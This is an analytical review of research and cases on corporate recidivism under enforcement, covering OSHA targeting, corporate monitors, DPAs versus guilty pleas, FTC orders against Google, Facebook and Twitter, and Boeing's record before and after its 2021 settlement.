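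The model used several measures of a workplace's past injuries: its average number of serious injuries over the previous four years, its injury rates one, two and three years earlier, and the number of times it had been on OSHA's lists. It also used facts unrelated to the workplace's own record, such as its size and age, how promptly it paid its bills, and the average injury rate in its industry and state. The model didn't include past violations at the workplace, but it did include whether OSHA had inspected the workplace before and whether a complaint had prompted an inspection.

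A predicted risk can therefore differ a lot from a past record. Suppose two plants have 100 workers each. Over the past four years, the first had 14 injuries two years ago and two in each of the other years, while the second had eight every year. Under OSHA's rule, an inspector would visit the first plant, even though it averaged only five injuries a year. If inspections were based on a forecast, the inspector would visit the second plant, unless something else about it, such as a much safer industry, suggested that its injury count was high because of bad luck.

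Conversable Economist attributes the four-year rule's strong results to a longer record filtering out bad luck. That is surely part of the explanation, but the rules also seem to rank workplaces differently. OSHA ranked them by injury rate, whereas the alternatives apparently use the number of injuries, which puts large sites higher on the list. A plant with 1,000 workers and a rate of 4 per 100 has 40 injuries a year, while a plant with 50 workers and a rate of 12 has six. If an inspection prevents 9% of injuries, it prevents 3.6 a year at the large plant and about 0.5 at the small one. Some of the gain from the better rules therefore probably comes from inspecting sites with more workers rather than from better identifying careless managers.

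The model's predictions explained 68% of the variation in later injuries, which is very high for this field, but a model using only each site's size would also have explained some of that variation.

These comparisons are less certain than the effect of the inspections, because OSHA never tried the other rules. The researchers had to assume that patterns in the lottery would hold for the rest of the lists. They checked that the model predicted injuries equally well for workplaces outside the lottery, and that a model trained on data up to 2006 would still have helped in 2007 to 2010. Because every workplace in the exercise was already on OSHA's lists, the results can show how to choose among workplaces with bad records, but not how much worse those workplaces are than ones with good records.

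A plain four-year record did nearly as well as the best model, which is useful for a regulator without a data scientist. A record seems to predict best when it covers several years and people don't give the latest year too much weight.

### Companies with a monitor on site

An OSHA inspection is brief, but a corporate monitor may stay for years and can sometimes order a company to change how it works. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) examines whether companies break fewer rules while a monitor is there, and whether any improvement lasts after the monitor leaves.

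The study covers 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements (DPAs and NPAs) that listed companies signed between 2001 and 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor, and the other 134 served as the comparison group. The researchers used Violation Tracker to count all of each company's violations from 2000 to 2019, whether or not they were related to the original crime. Nearly two thirds of the violations concerned employment or the environment.

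The study used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in violations at monitored companies with the change at unmonitored ones. In the simplest version, violations during the agreement were about 14% lower than before the original offence at monitored companies and about 12% higher at unmonitored ones. This is a 23% fall relative to unmonitored companies. The relative fall ranged from 18% to 25% in versions that adjusted for other terms of the agreements.

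Gallo and colleagues translate this into 8 to 12 fewer violations per company by applying the percentages to the average of 46 violations over the whole period. But the agreements lasted only about two and a half years, so at the companies' usual rate the reduction would be one or two violations each.

After the monitor left, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that violations returned to their earlier level. In the simplest version of the analysis, monitored companies still had about 9% fewer violations than the others afterwards, with a margin of error from 26% fewer to 12% more. The researchers may be right, but these figures fit a modest lasting improvement about as well as they fit no improvement.

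Violation Tracker also doesn't give the year of the misconduct, and a penalty can come years later. If the delay is long, some penalties imposed during a monitorship are for misconduct before it began, and some imposed afterward are for misconduct during it. Safety and environmental cases tend to move faster than fraud cases, so this problem probably affects a minority of the violations.

Prosecutors did not assign monitors at random. They were more likely to require one when the penalty was large, when the company hadn't reported its own crime, and when its board had fewer independent directors. Gallo and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching companies on such features and on the wording of their agreements. The results held in most versions of the analysis. In one matched comparison, however, monitored companies already had about 17% fewer violations than expected in the years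 between the offence and the agreement, before any monitor arrived.

The study therefore shows an association, but the monitor is a plausible cause because violations fell while the monitor was in place and seem to have risen afterwards. Violations might also have fallen because regulators were more lenient with a company that already had a monitor, but inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency didn't drop during that time.

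To find out why violations fell, the researchers tried to measure company culture. They used machine learning to score how executives talked about ethics and compliance in their unscripted answers to analysts' questions on investor calls. Monitored companies' scores improved while the monitor was on site and declined afterward. In a further analysis, they attributed the fall in violations to this change and found no separate effect of the monitor.

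This is weak evidence about culture. Executives have an obvious reason to talk about compliance while a monitor is in place, and analysts have a reason to ask about it. The researchers acknowledge that the commitment may be only "purported". Talk and violations also changed at the same time, so the analysis can't establish that one caused the other.

Still, the fading is consistent with companies treating the monitor as a temporary burden. The researchers estimate that monitors cost about 2% of a company's income. Monitored companies also produced fewer patents, even after the monitor left. The improvement in how executives talked lasted longer when the monitor had monitored a company before or stayed longer.

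Companies whose agreements required them to change their accounting or internal controls had about 26% fewer violations than other companies after the agreements ended. But they already had about 19% fewer before signing, so most of the difference can't be due to the requirement.

A company's record under a monitor deserves less weight than it might seem to, because the company is watched more closely then than it is likely to be afterward. Prosecutors may mistake two and a half years without known misconduct for proof of reform.

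### Deferred prosecution compared with guilty pleas

Public Citizen's list of companies that reoffended after a DPA or NPA had no comparison group. Shirley's working paper *Crime and Punishment* (2023) has one. It covers 212 federal criminal settlements by listed American companies between 2001 and 2018, including 127 DPAs or NPAs and 85 guilty pleas. Shirley used fixed effects to compare the years before each company's first settlement with the years after it.

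The table shows the change in a company's chance of each event in a given year. The last column shows the probability of a gap at least this large between the two kinds of settlement if they had the same effect.

| Event | After a DPA or NPA | After a guilty plea | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime that led to a federal prosecution | 14 points lower | 2 points higher | 4% |
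| SEC accounting case | 8 points lower | No change | 12% |
| Regulatory violation | 7 points higher | No change | 12% |
| Restatement involving fraud or the SEC | 3 points higher | 6 points higher | 31% |

Shirley concludes that DPAs deter serious misconduct better than guilty pleas do, but that companies with DPAs commit more regulatory violations. The difference between the two kinds of settlement is statistically significant at the 5% level only for prosecutions. The claim about regulatory violations is especially shaky because, among companies prosecuted for financial crimes (including fraud, bribery and price-fixing), the yearly chance of a violation rose more after guilty pleas (15 percentage points) than after DPAs (9 points).

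The type of crime may explain the result for prosecutions too. Prosecutors settled 84% of the financial crimes with DPAs or NPAs, but 30 of the 34 environmental crimes with guilty pleas, so comparing the two kinds of settlement largely means comparing bribery and fraud with pollution. For financial crimes alone, the chance of a new prosecuted crime fell by 18 points after DPAs and 21 points after guilty pleas, nearly the same drop. Within this group, there was still a clear difference in accounting cases, which fell after DPAs and rose after pleas, but only 18 of the financial cases ended in a plea.

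Part of the fall in prosecuted crimes also seems to result from the method. For the rate to drop by 14 points, companies must have been committing such crimes in at least 14% of the years before they settled. Only 22 of the roughly 184 companies had more than one case, so the earlier years must include the crimes that led to the first settlement. Every company was in the sample because of such a crime, so the rate was almost certain to fall afterwards. This effect would be largest for crimes that go on for years, as bribery often does, and such crimes usually end in DPAs.

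The data also stop in 2018, only two years after the latest settlements in the analysis. Shirley estimates that two to four years typically pass between the end of misconduct and its punishment, so some companies that look reformed may have reoffended without being caught yet.

If the disagreement between the measures is real, one possible reason is that a DPA for bribery makes a company check its payments to foreign officials but doesn't stop its factories from breaking safety rules. This would resemble Fan and colleagues' finding that cited companies had fewer repeats of the same violation but more violations of other kinds. Another possible reason is that prosecutors can choose what to count as a new crime. If they respond to fresh misconduct by extending an existing agreement, the company won't appear as a repeat offender, whereas a safety inspector who finds an unguarded machine will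 usually record it.

Shirley sees the rise in regulatory violations as confirming what Gallo and colleagues found. But in their study, violations at the companies without monitors were only about 3% higher after the agreement ended than before the offence, which is well within the margin of error. The studies also measure violations differently, since Shirley records only whether a company had any in a year, while Gallo and colleagues count them all.

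Shirley also tested whether particular DPA terms affected later crimes. Companies that had to hire a monitor, appoint a compliance overseer or improve their compliance programme did no better than companies with DPAs that lacked those terms. The sample included only 36 monitors and 19 overseers, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

Like the monitor study, this is evidence of association, as Shirley acknowledges, because prosecutors don't publish their reasons for choosing one kind of settlement over another. Knowing whether a company's old case ended in a DPA or a guilty plea is little help in predicting its future conduct. The form of the settlement mostly indicates what kind of crime it was.

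## How companies behaved under consent decrees and agency orders

A company that signs a consent decree or order knows what it must stop doing, and an agency is responsible for checking that it stops. A violation therefore looks like much stronger evidence against the company than an ordinary second offence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the agency checks and how many other companies complied with their orders.

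### What an order requires and who checks

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, settles most of its cases with orders. *FTC Consumer Protection Orders* (Villafranco and deLorimier, 2025) describes their terms. An order bans the conduct that led to the case and usually some related conduct, a practice lawyers call "fencing-in". If a company made unsupported claims about one dietary supplement, for example, it may need scientific evidence for health claims about all its products. A company under an order also has to keep records, report on its compliance and often pay money. It can sign without admitting liability. Since 1995, orders that the FTC issues itself have lasted 20 years, while those from a federal court normally have no end date.

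Much of the checking of compliance with orders is done on paper. *OIG Survey of the Systems and Processes Used by FTC Staff*, by the FTC's inspector general, Zirkel, describes the routine in the late 1990s. A company usually had 60 days to explain in writing how it had changed its practices. A staff member reviewed the report, asked for more information if necessary, and recommended either closing the matter or investigating. About two thirds of the reports under review in the six months to March 1999 were incomplete, though this did not mean the companies had broken their orders. Zirkel judged the monitoring effective overall, but the staff depended heavily on what companies told them. In one case from Zirkel's sample, the staff declined a company's invitation to inspect its records because they were already convinced of its good faith.

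Many privacy and data security orders also require an assessment by an outside firm. FTC lawyers review the assessment and can demand more data or a new assessment, as the FTC explained in 2015.

If the FTC believes a company has broken one of the agency's own orders, it can refer the case to the Justice Department, which asks a court for a civil penalty. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation, according to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*. The FTC warns that a seriously deficient or misleading compliance report can itself count as a violation. A company that breaks a court order can face a contempt case. Dolan and Kolish (2002), in *Project Scofflaw's First Five Years*, explain that civil contempt requires "clear and convincing" evidence and criminal contempt requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Only the Justice Department can bring a criminal contempt case, and it weighs the cost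 of a prosecution against the likely benefit, so some real breaches never reach a court.

Google, Facebook and Twitter agreed to pay penalties before a judge ruled on whether they had broken their orders. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company broke the law to start such a case, so the account below is mostly the FTC's. Prosecutors have even more control under a deferred prosecution agreement and can declare a breach themselves, as they did with Boeing's 2021 agreement.

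### Google, Facebook and Twitter

An October 2011 FTC order barred Google from misrepresenting how much control people had over the collection of their information. The order settled accusations that Google had broken its privacy promises when it launched a social network called Google Buzz. Less than a year later, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million for breaching the order. According to the FTC, Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would block its advertising cookies, which are small files that track the sites a person visits, but then exploited an exception in those settings to place the cookies anyway.

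A Wall Street Journal article revealed in February 2012, within about four months of the order, that Google had placed the cookies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Approves $22.5 Million Consent Decree to Settle Charges*. The product was unrelated to Buzz, but the alleged offence was of the same kind, a false statement about users' control over their data. It is less clear that Google relapsed. The FTC said only that Google placed the cookies for several months in 2011 and 2012, so the practice may have begun before the order. If so, Google failed to check its existing products against the promise it had just signed. Google denied liability, and one of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because it allowed the denial.

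An FTC order that became final in August 2012 barred Facebook from misleading users about how far it shared their information with outside companies, and required it to run a reasonable privacy programme. Facebook was then letting app developers collect data about the friends of people who used their apps, and had disclosed this in a notice on its main privacy page in May 2012. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook breached the order, and said the company took the notice down four months after the order became final but kept sharing the data.

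In 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop giving developers data about users' friends, but the FTC alleges that some developers could still get this data until at least June 2018. The practice became a scandal in March 2018, when newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users. Facebook had removed its notice about the practice more than five years earlier. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year.

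This was very close to what the order prohibited. If the FTC's account is right, ignorance is a poor excuse, because Facebook had posted the notice and then removed it. The 2012 order already provided for an outside assessor, yet the sharing went on for years. Under the new order, which took effect in 2020, the assessor can't rely mainly on what managers say, and the FTC can remove the assessor. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has to certify compliance every quarter and faces personal penalties if he does so falsely. These changes suggest the FTC thought the earlier assessments had relied too much on Facebook's word.

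In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta, formerly Facebook, of breaking both orders. It proposed to ban the company from making money from the data of anyone under 18, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that Meta's privacy programme had no material gaps.

Most of the specific misconduct that the FTC alleged against Meta happened before the 2020 order, so it is weak evidence of whether that order worked. Until mid-2019, children using the Messenger Kids app could sometimes talk to people their parents hadn't approved, and some developers kept access to data until mid-2020 even though Facebook had promised to cut them off. The assessor also found several gaps in the privacy programme that the order required. Those gaps are better evidence of how Meta behaved under the order, although such gaps don't always harm anyone.

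The allegations are unresolved. Meta disputes them, and its lawyer argued at a hearing before the FTC (2024) that the agency had no power to change the order even if the allegations were true. A federal judge dismissed Meta's court challenge on this point, but an appeals court revived it (Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). In April 2026, the government asked the lower court to reject Meta's renewed motion (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). In November 2026, three and a half years into the dispute, Meta was still arguing that only the court has authority over the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

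In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for false statements about data privacy, including some made after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The case covered related conduct but didn't enforce the FTC's orders. Because the ruling followed a trial, it is firmer evidence than a settlement in which the company admits nothing.

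After two data breaches, Twitter signed an FTC order in 2011 that barred it from misrepresenting how it protected users' private information. In 2013 it began asking people for a phone number or email address to secure their accounts. According to the FTC, more than 140 million people gave one between 2014 and 2019, and Twitter let advertisers use the details to target them. Pixel Envy's *FTC Fines Twitter $150 Million for Using Security Features for Targeted Advertising* notes that Twitter disclosed the problem itself in 2019. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, or about a dollar for each of those users. The legal maximum would have run into trillions of dollars if each user had counted as one violation, so the amount reflects bargaining more than the seriousness of the violation.

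Twitter's later conduct broke the same promise as its original offence but seems to have had a different cause. Poor security let intruders in before 2011, whereas the later misuse of phone numbers came from the advertising business. Twitter could have fixed every weakness the hackers exploited and still broken the order.

In 2019, the FTC accused Facebook of the same misuse of phone numbers. The two companies were under separate orders but both depended on advertising, so their business model may be more to blame than either company's character. That would fit Kedia and colleagues' finding that an industry's record predicted false accounts better than a company's own record did. Knowing whether social networks under no order did the same would help test this explanation, but the FTC couldn't have charged them with breaching an order.

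### Diesel engines and drug marketing

The D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court that revived Meta's challenge, described a consent decree as "essentially a contract". It cited its own 2014 ruling against a Volvo company, which arose from an earlier set of decrees. In 1998 seven truck engine makers, including Volvo, Caterpillar and Cummins, settled charges that their software kept emissions low in laboratory tests but let them rise on the highway. They paid $83.4 million in penalties and agreed to meet future emission limits ahead of schedule.

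Volvo had to pay about $72 million because thousands of its 2005 model-year engines did not meet emissions limits that its consent decree applied early. Those engines met the ordinary limits of the time, so a competitor that had not signed a decree could have sold them legally. Companies under orders can therefore have more violations than other companies even if they behave no worse.

Cummins's record is more troubling. In 2023 it agreed to pay $1.675 billion, the largest civil penalty ever under the Clean Air Act. The government alleged that Cummins engines in about 630,000 Ram pickup trucks from the 2013 to 2019 model years had software that weakened their emission controls on the road. Cummins didn't admit wrongdoing. The allegation was very similar to the one in 1998, but the trucks were built about fifteen years later, so this was a repeat offence rather than a prompt breach of the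 decree.

The 1998 decree would have counted for little by 2013 under the Justice Department's usual discount for civil settlements more than five years old, but it would have been a good guide to what to test. Many of the people responsible had presumably left Cummins by then, but the temptation to evade emissions limits remained, because controlling nitrogen oxides in a diesel engine tends to increase fuel use or reduce performance. The later case may be evidence about diesel engines as much as about Cummins, since other engine makers face the same temptation.

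Drug companies that settle fraud cases often sign a corporate integrity agreement with the inspector general of the US health department, who in return agrees not to bar them from Medicare and other federal health programmes. For about five years, the company has to train its staff, report annually and pay for an outside reviewer. The inspector general can fine the company for each day it misses a duty and can exclude it from the programmes for a serious breach. But exclusion is a weak threat against a large drug company because it would also harm patients who need its medicines.

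Pfizer signed a corporate integrity agreement in 2004, just after Warner-Lambert, which it had bought four years earlier, pleaded guilty to promoting the epilepsy drug Neurontin for unapproved uses. In 2009 Pfizer paid $2.3 billion to settle similar charges over the painkiller Bextra and three other drugs. Some of the conduct had started before the agreement, but Lyrica, one of the drugs, went on sale only in 2005, so any illegal promotion of it must have happened afterwards. A Pfizer subsidiary pleaded guilty over Bextra, while Pfizer denied most of the civil allegations.

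AstraZeneca signed an integrity agreement in 2003, then paid $520 million in 2010 over its marketing of the antipsychotic Seroquel between 2001 and 2006. It denied the allegations. Its earlier case concerned free samples and the pricing of a cancer drug, so its two cases were less alike than Pfizer's.

The Neurontin offence began at Warner-Lambert before Pfizer bought the company. The Justice Department's current rules give little weight to an acquired company's earlier offences if the buyer has dealt with their causes. At Pfizer, the inherited offence was a good predictor of later misconduct, perhaps because both companies rewarded sales staff in similar ways.

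### How often companies break their orders

All these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often companies break their orders. The FTC has published figures that allow a rough estimate.

| FTC orders | Orders or defendants | Actions over breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers, fiscal years 1996–2025 | 368 consent orders | 11 |
| Other competition cases, fiscal years 1996–2025 | 131 consent orders | 3 |
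| Consumer protection court orders, 1996–2001 | More than 160 new defendants in 1999 alone | 27 defendants |
| Orders enforced since January 2018, mostly consumer protection | No published total | At least 21 |

The competition figures are sums of the yearly entries in the FTC's *Competition Enforcement Database*, whose printed totals leave out the years since 2019. They amount to about three actions per 100 consent orders. This ratio is rough because some actions may concern orders from before 1996, and recent orders will remain in force for years. Merger orders also tend to require something easy to check, such as the sale of a factory, so they are a poor guide to how companies behave under a privacy order.

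The 27 defendants come from Dolan and Kolish's account of the FTC's campaign against people who ignored court orders. If the FTC had added 160 defendants every year, 27 would be about 3% of those added over five years. But the FTC was also watching people from earlier cases, which would lower the percentage. Most of the 27 were individuals running frauds such as fake diploma schools and credit repair scams, and have little in common with Google.

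These figures measure how often the government took action, so the true breach rate could be far higher. The FTC was well placed to measure that rate, because its staff completed compliance reviews of nearly 400 defendants between July 2010 and October 2015. It announced the number of reviews but didn't say how many defendants had broken their orders. Zirkel had run into a similar problem in 1999, when the staff's six-monthly summaries didn't show how many reports they were reviewing or which breaches might lead to penalties.

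No good count of breaches seems to exist for corporate integrity agreements or environmental decrees. Famous cases can't show how common breaches are, because newspapers rarely cover companies that comply. Three breaches would be alarming among ten similar orders but fairly reassuring among 300. The press also pays more attention to Google than to a small retailer, so a similar breach at the retailer might never come to light. Even an accurate breach rate would mean little without the rate of similar misconduct at companies that had no order.

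The timing of breaches is slightly better documented. Villafranco and deLorimier, who defend companies in FTC cases, found that 12 of the 21 actions since 2018 came within five years of the order, and 17 within ten. They argue that 20-year orders are therefore longer than deterrence requires, and suggest a five-year limit as one option. Their figures suggest that the risk is highest in the early years. If the FTC issued about the same number of 20-year orders every year, orders less than five years old would make up a quarter of those in force, but they accounted for 57% of the actions. This may be partly because FTC staff monitor new orders most closely.

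Regulators may act long after a company breaches an order, though. The FTC acted against Twitter eleven years after its order, over conduct that began two or three years after the order. A five-year order would have expired in 2016, while Twitter was still giving users' phone numbers to its advertising business. A five-year order against Facebook would have expired in 2017, before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Five years without an enforcement action are therefore weaker evidence of reform than they appear.

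### Release from an order

In February 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. This was one of the harshest restrictions an American regulator has placed on a bank. To have the cap removed, Wells Fargo had to draw up plans for better board oversight and risk control, get the Fed to approve them, carry them out and pass an outside review. The Fed lifted the cap in June 2025, more than seven years later, but left other parts of the order in place at the time.

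The Fed's decision to lift Wells Fargo's asset cap is better evidence of reform than a clean record, which may only mean that nobody looked for misconduct. Fed examiners had years of access to the bank and decided that the new controls were in place. The bank also lost business every year the cap lasted, which gave it a continuing reason to fix its controls that a single fine wouldn't have.

But the Fed judged Wells Fargo's controls while examiners were watching closely and the bank badly wanted to grow. Those controls may weaken now that the pressure has eased, just as violations seem to have risen again at some companies after their monitors left. Other regulators also penalised the bank while the Fed's cap on its assets was in force. One fined it $250 million in 2021 for failing to meet the terms of a different order, and another ordered it to pay $3.7 billion in 2022 for mistreating borrowers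 and account holders, though some of that conduct predated the cap. A fair test would compare Wells Fargo's violations since the cap was lifted in June 2025 with those of other large banks, but it is too early for that.

An order can also end for reasons unrelated to good behaviour. TikTok settled FTC charges in 2019 that it had broken the law on children's privacy, and in 2024 the Justice Department sued it under the same law. The two sides then proposed a $400 million settlement that would also have cancelled the 2019 one, but a judge rejected it in September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

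## Boeing's record before and after its 2021 settlement

Boeing settled with its safety regulator, breached the settlement and reached a new one, and later did the same with federal prosecutors. Many of the documents are public, so readers can check how closely its later failures resembled the earlier ones.

### The 2015 agreement with the aviation regulator

In December 2015 Boeing settled 13 investigations by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves the designs of American airliners and checks how manufacturers build them. The case numbers run from 2010 to 2015. The FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015) describes most of the cases as "apparent failures of corrective action", meaning that Boeing had apparently not fixed problems it had promised to fix. Boeing paid $12 million, then the FAA's second-largest settlement for regulatory violations (Chew, 2015, *Boeing Was Just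 Hit With a $12 Million Fine*). It would owe up to $24 million more if it didn't keep its commitments over the next five years.

Those commitments required Boeing to consider compliance when evaluating managers, audit its suppliers and look for the root cause of each violation the FAA alleged. Boeing also had to stop improper "stamping". Its mechanics and inspectors stamp a paper or electronic record to confirm that a job meets requirements. The agreement required that, after the first year, the FAA find no repeats of improper stamping that an approved fix should have prevented. It also set a scale of penalties for cases in which one employee repeatedly made false stamps for the same job, with a top band for more than 2,500 false stamps.

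When it made the agreement, Boeing (2015) promised to "never compromise on our commitment to quality and compliance". In February 2021 the FAA (2021) charged it $5.4 million of the deferred $24 million because it had missed some targets and some managers hadn't given compliance enough priority. The penalty was supposed to be proportionate to the shortfall, so the FAA presumably thought Boeing had kept many of its commitments. Outsiders can't check this because most of the numerical targets are blacked out in the public copy of the agreement.

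Boeing also agreed to pay $1.21 million over two other cases, which mainly concerned pressure on employees who carry out inspections and approvals for the FAA under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to judge its aircraft independently. The FAA re-examined the evidence and, in its *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2021), dropped an allegation that Boeing had retaliated against a manager who reported such pressure.

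A third settlement followed in May 2021. The FAA's *Boeing Settlement Agreement* (2021) set a penalty of $27.2 million, $10.2 million of it deferred, for three cases from 2019 and 2020. One concerned unapproved sensors on 737 MAX aircraft. The agreement also required Boeing to tighten its control of parts that suppliers had shipped with required tests unfinished or failed.

### The deception over the 737 MAX

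The crime that led to Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) concerned pilot training. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose pitch up in a certain sharp, high-speed turn. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down.

Boeing's *Form 8-K* (2025), which reproduces its latest agreement with prosecutors, contains the facts the company has admitted. In June 2015 Boeing employees told the FAA group responsible for pilot training that MCAS could activate only in certain turns. Boeing later expanded MCAS to work at nearly all speeds, including around take-off and landing. The company told the FAA staff who assessed the aircraft's airworthiness about the change, but not the group that decided how much training pilots needed.

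Boeing wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require no more than "Level B" training for the 737 MAX, which pilots could complete on a tablet in a few hours. A stricter level would have required flight simulator sessions, making the aircraft less attractive to airlines that already flew the older 737. In 2014, one of two Boeing pilots working on the training requirements wrote to the other that nothing could be allowed to jeopardise Level B. According to the Department of Justice's charge, a Boeing employee told the FAA in January 2017 to delete MCAS, a flight-control system, from its training report because it operated "way outside the normal operating envelope".

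Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor (Yamat and Stengle, 2025, *Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge*).

The conspiracy Boeing admitted to began by November 2016, less than a year after the 2015 agreement took effect. That agreement dealt with production, audits and paperwork, so hiding information about pilot training didn't obviously breach it. But its broader aim was to make Boeing's managers take the FAA's rules more seriously, and it clearly didn't do that everywhere in the company.

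### From the DPA to the dismissed charge

Under the DPA of January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. For three years it also had to run a compliance programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations, and report on its progress every three months. Prosecutors took the 2015 FAA settlement into account, according to JD Supra. They still didn't require a monitor, because they attributed the deception to specific individuals and didn't think it was pervasive, as PubKGroup explains. In 2022, a jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot, the only person charged over the deception.

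On January 5, 2024, two days before the three-year term of Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement was due to end, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. Nobody died. In May, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement, according to the department's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

The Department found, from evidence about three practices, that Boeing had failed to extend its anti-fraud programme to its factories, where false or missing records could lead the company to certify an unsafe aircraft. It didn't accuse Boeing of a second fraud, and its written reasons for finding a breach don't mention the door plug.

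Boeing finished some jobs out of sequence, which can mean removing parts that workers have already installed. Its own assessments from 2021 to 2023 identified this as a risk, but prosecutors concluded that senior executives had prioritized moving aircraft through the factory over reducing that risk. Employees had also removed parts without creating the required record, a problem the FAA had raised repeatedly since 2019. Boeing had received hundreds of internal reports about the stamps employees use to certify their work, and in April 2024 it disclosed false stamps at its 787 factory in South Carolina.

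These are prosecutors' conclusions, which Boeing hasn't admitted and no court has tested. Prosecutors and Boeing then negotiated a guilty plea, which the judge rejected. They later negotiated a non-prosecution agreement (NPA).

| | DPA, January 2021 | Plea deal, July 2024 | NPA, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes, if the judge had approved | No |
| New criminal fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
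| Required spending on compliance and safety | None specified | $455 million | $455 million |
| Outside check | None | Independent monitor for three years | Consultant chosen by Boeing for two years |

The plea terms come from Radical Compliance's *A Look at Boeing's Plea Agreement*. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024 as contrary to the public interest, according to *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, which the families' lawyer wrote for The Volokh Conspiracy. The Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea after the change of administration. The non-prosecution agreement also gave the families another $444.5 million, bringing the agreement's total to about $1.1 billion, though the $455 million includes spending since July 2024.

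Prosecutors justified the non-prosecution agreement by citing Boeing's improvements since the plea deal and the risk of losing at trial (Fortune, 2025). Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no power to refuse, but he criticised the agreement for not holding Boeing accountable enough to protect passengers (Yamat and Stengle).

The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on March 31, 2026, in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, and confirmed that prosecutors can bring the charge again if Boeing breaches the NPA. The families asked the full court to hear the case in April, and it refused in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). By September, payments to the families were about to begin (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). An equal split comes to about $1.28 million for each person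 killed.

Boeing therefore has no conviction over the 737 MAX. A researcher who counted only convictions would miss the case, while one who counted settlements would find two for the same fraud.

### Whether the door plug repeated the deception

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the door plug lacked the four bolts meant to hold it in place. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug in September 2023 to allow repairs to damaged rivets. Nobody created the removal record that should have prompted a check that the bolts were back. In its 2025 report, the board blamed Boeing for not giving workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix repeated problems with the removal process.

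The door plug failure was different in kind from the deception over MCAS. Two pilots misled the FAA to save airlines money on training, whereas the factory workers had nothing to gain from leaving out the bolts. The door plug failure is much more like the cases Boeing settled in 2015.

| Problem | Earlier evidence | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known production problems left unfixed | 2015 settlement | Breach finding in 2024, accident report in 2025 |
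| Improper or false stamping | 2015 settlement | False stamps disclosed in 2024 |
| Pressure on employees acting for the FAA | Cases settled in February 2021 | Fine proposed in September 2025 |
| Misleading the FAA about an aircraft's design | Admitted conspiracy, 2016–2018 | No established repeat |

The deception and the bad production could still share a cause. Commercial pressure is the obvious candidate, since the pilots were protecting a selling point and the executives wanted aircraft to keep moving through the factory. But every aircraft manufacturer faces pressure over costs and deadlines, so that pressure doesn't explain why Boeing in particular failed. Comparing Boeing with Airbus would help, but an American prosecutor has no reason to do that.

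Prosecutors gave a narrower explanation, saying that Boeing's compliance staff had too little influence over the rest of the company. Boeing had no central compliance department until May 2020. After the DPA, it introduced rules and training on dealing openly with regulators, which directly addressed the MCAS deception. But its compliance staff had little to do with the factories' record-keeping. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in companies' workplace safety violations.

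An expert panel's February 2024 report on Boeing's safety culture provides some support for the view that the company's problems before and after the settlement had a common cause. Congress had ordered the review in 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety. It also found employees who doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit that acts for the FAA, which made retaliation harder, but the panel thought it could still happen.

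The panel had done most of its work before the door plug failed, so hindsight probably didn't influence its findings much. But its job was to review Boeing's culture and procedures, and it didn't investigate particular accidents, so its findings can't show that poor communication led to either the deception or the missing bolts.

The cases about pressure on delegated employees are better evidence of a link because they combine the two problems. A manager who pushes such an employee to approve an aircraft is trying to keep production moving by weakening the FAA's check on it. Although these cases brought some of Boeing's smallest fines, they may be better evidence of a shared cause than the cases with larger fines.

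### Production and oversight in 2025 and 2026

After the door plug failed, the FAA capped 737 production at 38 aircraft a month. In October 2025 it agreed to let Boeing build 42, as Boeing (2025) told investors. The FAA had also taken away Boeing's authority to issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of that authority, and Boeing and FAA inspectors began issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

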